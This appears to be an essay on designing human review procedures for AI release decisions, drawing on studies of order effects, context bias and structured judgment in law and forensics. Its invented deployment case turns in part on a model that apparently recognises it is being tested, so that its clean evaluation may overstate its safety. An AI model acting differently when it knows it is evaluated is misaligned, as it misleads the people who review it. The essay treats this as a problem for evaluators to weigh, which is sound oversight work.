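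Some AI researchers have suggested reviewing the safety case alongside a risk case, an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. The Gemini team's counter-cases are meant to show only that the developer hasn't proved its claim. Neither paper tests whether arguing the other side leads to better decisions.

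### Stating confidence in a safety case

The Gemini reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion. Under this method, assessing confidence makes most sense once the logic is sound and the author has dealt with the defeaters. DeepMind's case had not reached that stage, so the reviewers gave it no confidence level. This rule keeps reviewers from attaching a precise figure to an unsound argument, but it offers little help to a committee that must decide while doubts remain.

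Barrett and colleagues also recommend less demanding steps. Developers could state their confidence in the top claim, or at least name the weakest parts of the case and the evidence that would overturn it. They could also estimate the risk from each unanswered defeater. Reviewers would ideally pick out the weakest parts themselves before reading the developer's list. METR asked for something similar in 2025, when it complained that Anthropic had not made clear which evidence its conclusions depended on most.

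Other industries set numerical targets for how much a safeguard must reduce a risk. Feakins and colleagues think similar standards could help AI developers, but they doubt that many of the quantitative methods used elsewhere will work for systems as unpredictable as AI.

Even rough figures can show where a case is weakest. In the invented example, a flaw shared by the two sets of tests left the reader 89% sure of the second branch. Suppose the reader is 80% sure of the first branch, which is that a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm. If the branches are independent, the reader can be 71% sure of the whole argument. Perfect tests would raise this only to 80%, so the developer should also work on the first branch.

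The 71% is not the probability that the model is safe, because the model might be harmless for reasons unrelated to the argument. This is how METR could find fault with Anthropic's reasoning and still accept its conclusion. A committee should therefore ask reviewers both how well the case supports its conclusion and how likely they think the conclusion is to be true, given everything else they know.

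## Order, separation and independence in the review procedure

A company can change a review without changing its documents by deciding when people see each document, what they write down as they read, and when they may talk to one another. Such rules require little work compared with a 100-item chart or a safety case review that takes four person-months. Researchers have tested several of these rules on legal and forensic judgments, and some popular ones did worse than their supporters expected.

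### Which side goes last

In American federal trials, the prosecution may answer the defence's closing argument, whereas in Germany the defendant has the last word. Engel, Timme and Glöckner (2020), in *Coherence-based reasoning and order effects in legal judgments*, tested whether order affects legal judgments. In the larger of their two experiments, 332 people read the theft case one item at a time and could not go back. Some read the incriminating evidence first, some read the exonerating evidence first, and the rest roughly alternated between the two. About half the participants also had to say midway which verdict they were leaning towards.

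| | Incriminating first | Alternating | Exonerating first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaned towards guilt midway | 60% | 27% | 12% |
| Convicted, having stated a leaning | 33% | 45% | 58% |
| Convicted, without stating one | 28% | 41% | 55% |

The evidence people read last influenced them most. Among those who stated no leaning, the rate differed by 27 points between the two one-sided orders, and alternating the evidence gave a rate in between. The smaller experiment, with 221 people, compared alternation only with the order that put incriminating evidence first. Alternation raised the estimated probability of guilt by roughly 10 points, but the difference in verdicts could easily have been due to chance.

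A rate in the middle isn't necessarily more accurate. The researchers calculated that the evidence in this case made guilt more than 99.9% probable, yet the average estimates in the larger experiment ranged from 53% to 69%. The order that produced the most convictions therefore came closest to the calculated answer. Alternation also didn't reduce coherence shifts, which Engel and colleagues found to be about the same size in every order.

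Deployment reviewers can reread a file, but this may not protect them from the effects of order. The Polish judges and lawyers studied by Wojciechowski and colleagues had printed booklets at home for about two weeks and could turn back at any time. Their ratings of guilt still differed with the order of the evidence, by 14 points out of 100 among judges and 8 among defence attorneys. The difference among lay people was 21 points. The researchers could not check how anyone read the booklets.

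Order doesn't always matter, though. In *Combined Anchoring*, Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) randomly varied whether 475 German law students saw the prosecution's or the defence's recommendation first. Both recommendations influenced the students, but the order had no effect. This may be because two recommendations are easier to keep in mind than a long file.

The order of whole cases can matter too. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports five studies, with 1,023 people, in which the order of two cases affected rulings on only one of them. A similar effect could occur when a committee reviews a borderline model right after an alarming one, and alternating the evidence within each file would not remove it.

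### Withholding context until the core evidence is judged

Forensic laboratories have a different concern about order, which is that information an examiner hears before making a judgment can bias it. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found an influence of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

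The usual remedy is linear sequential unmasking. An examiner studies and documents the mark from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print, so that the print can't influence what the examiner looks for in a smudge. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved towards this approach partly because it had wrongly identified a man named Mayfield, an error in which circular reasoning played a part. An expanded version covers other kinds of evidence and puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant material first. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) offers laboratories a worksheet for it.

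To use the method, someone has to decide what counts as context. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* uses likelihood ratios to define this. Information is relevant to an examiner's task if it changes how probable the evidence is under either hypothesis, and irrelevant if it could change only the examiner's prior belief about which hypothesis is likelier.

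In the invented deployment case, a person who rates the clean evaluation needs to know about the sign that the model recognized the test, because it changes how easily a harmful model would pass. The customer's complaint, the launch date and the chief executive's opinion don't affect this and can wait. The red-team transcript can also wait, unless it reveals something about how the model behaves in tests.

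*Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports a persistent objection that people decide more accurately when they know more. This is a good argument for giving the committee all the evidence, but a poor one for giving it all to the person who rates a single test. If that person lowers the test's rating because of an alarming transcript, and the committee then weighs both the rating and the transcript, the transcript counts twice.

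The method has done less well in studies of final judgments. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) gave 308 people a fictitious case of a man imprisoned for rape. Most of the participants had no experience of risk assessment. They applied part of a standard scale for predicting reoffending, learned that a correct score put the man's risk below average, and said whether their own assessment would match the score. Some also read facts that the scale doesn't use, such as his lack of empathy for the victim.

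| What participants read | Departed from the score |
|---|---|
| Only what the scale needed | 48% |
| Everything before scoring | 76% |
| The extra facts after scoring | 72% |

Nearly all the departures from the score were upwards. The data were about 7.5 times as probable if sequencing had no benefit as under the researchers' hypothesis that it had some. That ratio fell to 2.75 when the researchers left out the quarter of participants who scored the scale wrongly, so a small benefit remains possible. The study measured departures from the score, not accuracy, and a lack of empathy might be useful information to an expert.

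The published figures contain one hint in favour of sequencing. Of the participants who scored the scale before seeing the extra facts, 79% scored it correctly, compared with 68% of those who had already seen them. Oberlader and Verschuere did not set out to test this difference, but it fits the idea that sequencing keeps the extra facts from influencing the first judgment, though not the last.

Context may even count for more when it comes after the evidence. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) showed 252 people who work in death investigation the autopsy photographs from four fatal shootings. They gave each person background that suggested either suicide or homicide, before or after the photographs. When the background suggested suicide, 68% of the final answers were suicide if it came last and 45% if it came first.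 When it suggested homicide, the figures for homicide were 80% and 59%.

Participants often had good reason to let the background influence them, since some versions said police had opened fire on the dead person. The 20-point differences between orders are harder to defend, because both groups ended up with the same information. Many participants skipped questions, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

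Sequencing still leaves a record of what the core evidence seemed to support on its own. If a reviewer rates an evaluation as weak, reads a persuasive memo and then rates the evaluation as strong, a colleague can ask which part of the memo was about the evaluation. Neither experiment tested whether asking this would have changed the final answers.

People also disagree about which evidence is the core. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's allegation of abuse. Nineteen would read the transcript of the police interview before watching the recording, and 16 would do the reverse. Some thought the recording was the most accurate evidence, while others feared that the child's visible emotions would sway them. A release committee could disagree in much the same way about whether to begin with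 a red-team transcript or the failure rate.

Withholding context may also be impractical. *Decision-making at the crime scene* notes that colleagues start briefing investigators almost as soon as they arrive. Safety staff who have worked on a model for months already know what their colleagues think of it. The company would have to get the first ratings from people on another project, who would need time to understand the tests.

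### Recording judgments along the way

Writing down an interim judgment creates a useful record, but it might also commit the writer to that judgment. Otgaar and colleagues cite a study in which students who gave a tentative verdict of guilty were more likely to convict at the end. This doesn't show that stating the verdict affected the final decision, because a student who finds the first half of the evidence incriminating will probably lean towards conviction later, even if nobody asks for a tentative verdict.

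Engel and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing at random who had to state a leaning. Stating one raised the conviction rate by three to five percentage points, whatever the order of the evidence, and the differences were not reliable. Many people also departed from the leaning they had stated. Of those who saw the exonerating evidence first, 12% leaned towards guilt at the midpoint, but 58% convicted.

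Wojciechowski and colleagues found that giving an interim rating pushed people's final rating further towards the evidence in the second half of the case, the opposite of what commitment to the interim rating would produce. The researchers had predicted this using a model that borrows the mathematics of quantum theory and assumes that answering a question changes a person's state of mind. A simpler explanation may be that evidence of innocence stands out more to someone who has just called the suspect guilty. The effect appeared again in the first session of a follow-up with students, but not in a second session three weeks later.

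All these interim judgments were private, and a public vote might commit people more strongly.

How often people record a judgment matters too. Qiao and Lagnado found a 19-point order effect when people judged guilt after every item, but not when they judged each side's evidence as a set. The people who judged sets still recorded two judgments, one after each side, so stopping once halfway through to judge did not produce the effect.

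Judging evidence as a set also has a drawback, because without step-by-step records people seem to lose track of how strong they themselves think the items are. In Qiao and Lagnado's second study, people judged only the last side's evidence as a set. Those who read the defence's evidence last put the probability of guilt at 55%, although their own ratings of the evidence implied 70%. Those who read the prosecution's last put it at 61%, when their ratings implied 49%, though this difference was not reliable.

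Reviewers might benefit from both methods by rating how probable each item of evidence is under each hypothesis, without updating an overall verdict as they go. Qiao and Lagnado's participants answered both kinds of question at every stage, so the experiments can't show which kind produced the order effect.

### Separate scores before an overall view

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony designed the Mediating Assessments Protocol for large business decisions, such as whether to buy a competitor. They describe it in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. It works like this:

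1. Before the analysis, the decision-makers choose a handful of topics on which the decision depends.
2. Analysts study each topic separately and end each chapter of their report with a rating of how strongly its evidence argues for or against the deal, leaving aside how important the topic is.
3. At the meeting, members take the topics one by one. They consider each proposed rating alone, then discuss it and accept or change it.
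4. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole until all the ratings are on display, unless a fact emerges that would end the discussion. The members then talk about the decision and vote.

The version in the book *Noise*, quoted in *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, adds that each assessment should take an outside view where possible. For a release, reviewers would ask how similar models turned out, which would supply the base rate that charts and matrices tend to omit.

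This procedure targets narrative bias more directly than the others. A venture capital firm that adopted it bans summary narratives from its meetings until members have reviewed every assessment. A release committee could similarly wait to read the recommendation memo until it has scored the evaluations, the red-team work and the safeguards.

Most of the support comes from hiring. In 1956 Kahneman, then in the Israeli army, replaced interviewers' overall impressions of recruits with separate scores for six traits. A simple average of the scores predicted performance better than the old impressions. An intuitive judgment made after the scoring was also useful, and combining the two gave the best predictions. Dozens of later studies found that structured interviews lead to more accurate decisions than unstructured ones.

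The evidence for the protocol itself is much weaker. Members of the venture capital firm said that it saved time and had improved several investments, but measuring the results would take years. The protocol may also help a release committee less than structured interviews help an interviewer. Asking every candidate about the same traits produces better evidence as well as delaying the overall judgment, whereas a committee that scores an existing file only delays its judgment.

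Separate scoring could also hide the dependence between the two findings that decided the invented case. If the clean evaluation and the sign of test recognition are in different chapters, and members rate each chapter only on its own contents, the committee will arrive at 21% instead of 32% and release the model. Members could still notice the link in the final discussion, but it would be safer to put both findings in one chapter on how far the committee can trust the tests.

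Kahneman and his co-authors advise against fixing the weight of each topic in advance, because executives dislike formulas and topics can interact. Research on discrimination gives some reason to fix the weights anyway. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, summarises a review by Merla, Gabbert and Scott of 38 studies. The review found that deciding the importance of each criterion before seeing the candidates reduced gender discrimination in hiring, and that structured procedures reduced bias more reliably than asking people to correct themselves. Most of the studies measured only immediate effects. The review concerned bias about race, gender and similar traits, so it supports fixed weights in a deployment review only by analogy.

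### Considering the opposite

A reviewer considers the opposite by asking what would make the favoured conclusion wrong, or whether a test would have seemed just as well designed if its result had been different. This takes a few minutes and doesn't require a team, as a counter-case does. It is meant to reduce the habit of playing down contrary evidence, which seems to cause much of role-induced bias.

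A specific task may reduce bias more than a general instruction does. Spamann's reminder to be neutral narrowed the gap between opposing law students by only five points, whereas the bias disappeared when Babcock and colleagues had people write down the weaknesses of their own case. The studies used different people and cases, which could also explain the contrast.

The students in Erfurt did a version of this exercise by rating each item under both guilt and innocence, and the gap between their overall judgments fell only from 35 points to 31. The study had no comparison group, so even this small drop might have had another cause. Qiao and Lagnado's participants also considered both hypotheses at every step and still showed the 19-point order effect.

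Thinking about the other side may improve reviewers' ratings of individual pieces of evidence without much changing their overall impression. In that case, to benefit, a committee would have to combine the ratings by calculation, or at least compare them with its conclusion.

### Judging alone before discussion

If members write down their estimates before they talk, the chair can average judgments that colleagues have not influenced. Suppose five reviewers typically miss the right probability by 20 points, in random directions. If their errors are independent, the average typically misses by about 9 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, because the reviewers have already talked or have read the same memo, the average typically misses by about 15. This calculation uses the same formula that reduced 520 similar prompts to 153.

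Averaging reviewers' estimates cannot remove an error they all share. If five reviewers read the same memo and it leads each of them to underestimate the risk by 10 points, their average will be 10 points too low, even if they wrote their estimates privately.

Private estimates also show the chair whether members disagree. Disagreement seems to protect groups from distortion, so a chair who collects five estimates between 5% and 10% has a reason to bring in a critic before the discussion starts.

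The evidence that writing before talking improves the discussion itself is indirect. The Gemini reviewers' private notes proved useful, but nobody compared these reviewers with a team that talked from the beginning. Reviewers could also become attached to their private estimates. Asking them for a probability and their main reason for doubt, instead of a vote, may make it easier for them to change their minds.

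### The formats compared

The table includes Bayesian networks and counter-cases for comparison.

| Format | Error targeted | Best evidence | Setting tested | Cost | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating the two sides | Overweighting whatever comes last | 41% convicted, between 28% and 55% for one-sided orders | Mock theft trial | Low | Breaks up each side's argument |
| Core evidence first, context later | Context colouring the first reading | 72% departed from a risk score, against 76% without sequencing | Risk assessment, mostly by novices | Moderate | Late context may count for more |
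| A judgment after every item | Losing track of single items | Estimates close to people's own ratings, but a 19-point order effect | Mock murder trial | Moderate | Overweights the last items |
| Separate scores first | An early impression spreading to every topic | Structured interviews predict performance better | Hiring | Low to moderate | Hides links between topics |
| Considering the opposite | Playing down contrary evidence | Bias vanished in one experiment; a gap fell only from 35 to 31 points in another | Assigned sides; mock theft trial | Low | Can become a formality |
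| Private first judgments | Members copying one another | Arithmetic of averaging; indirect evidence on discussion | Little direct testing | Low | Early positions may harden |
| Bayesian network | Poor combination of sound ratings | A gap fell from 35 points to 10 or fewer | Mock theft trial | High | False precision |
| Counter-case | One-sided argument for safety | 20 specific doubts about one case, with no comparison group | Published AI safety case | High | Reviewers may become too harsh |

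The network most narrowed the gap between people who had reached opposite verdicts, but only in the calculated answers. None of these results comes from people deciding whether to release an AI model.

### A direct test

One or more AI companies could test the formats on their own reviewers. The researchers would build evidence packets from past releases, each containing only what reviewers had at the time. They would randomly assign safety staff to an ordinary review, a sequenced review or a review with separate scores. Within each format, members of half the committees would write down private estimates before talking.

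Each packet needs a question with a known answer. For example, "Did the company withdraw the update within a month because of its behaviour?" has a clear answer for the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and for many lesser-known updates. "Was the model safe?" is harder to settle, because an uneventful year may reflect luck or good safeguards. The researchers should tell reviewers what share of the packets describe cases that ended badly, since a sample chosen to include enough failures will have a higher proportion of them than real deployments do.

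Reviewers would give a probability, and the researchers would score it by squaring its difference from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An estimate of 32% scores 0.46 if the event happened and 0.10 if it did not. The number of packets limits this measure more than the number of reviewers does. If only five packets ended badly, a format could look accurate because it suited those five.

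Shifts in ratings are easier to detect. The extra facts in Oberlader and Verschuere's experiment had an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers would need roughly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large. Few safety teams are that big, which is one reason for companies to pool their staff. Each reviewer could also judge several packets, but never the same one twice. When Wojciechowski and colleagues reused cases after three weeks with the names changed, many students recognised the cases.

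Reviewers may also recognise a famous release, so the researchers would have to disguise the packets and ask afterwards whether anyone had guessed which release it was. Knowing that a case is a test can affect results even when its outcome is secret. Undark (2026) reports that firearms examiners in Houston sometimes spotted mock cases mixed into their normal work, and that their results changed when they spotted them. The reviewers in this test would all know that the reviews were exercises, so it could compare formats more reliably than it could predict behaviour in a real release.

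To measure narrative bias, half the reviewers in each format would get a memo presenting the facts as a complete story in favour of release, and half would get the same facts as a list. The difference between their estimates would show how much the story added. Other randomly chosen versions would reverse the order of the evidence, include the irrelevant customer complaint, or include the sign that the model recognises tests. With a good format, the complaint should not change how reviewers rate the clean evaluation, but the sign of test recognition should still lower that rating. If a format suppressed both changes, its reviewers would look less biased but would still release the model in the invented case.
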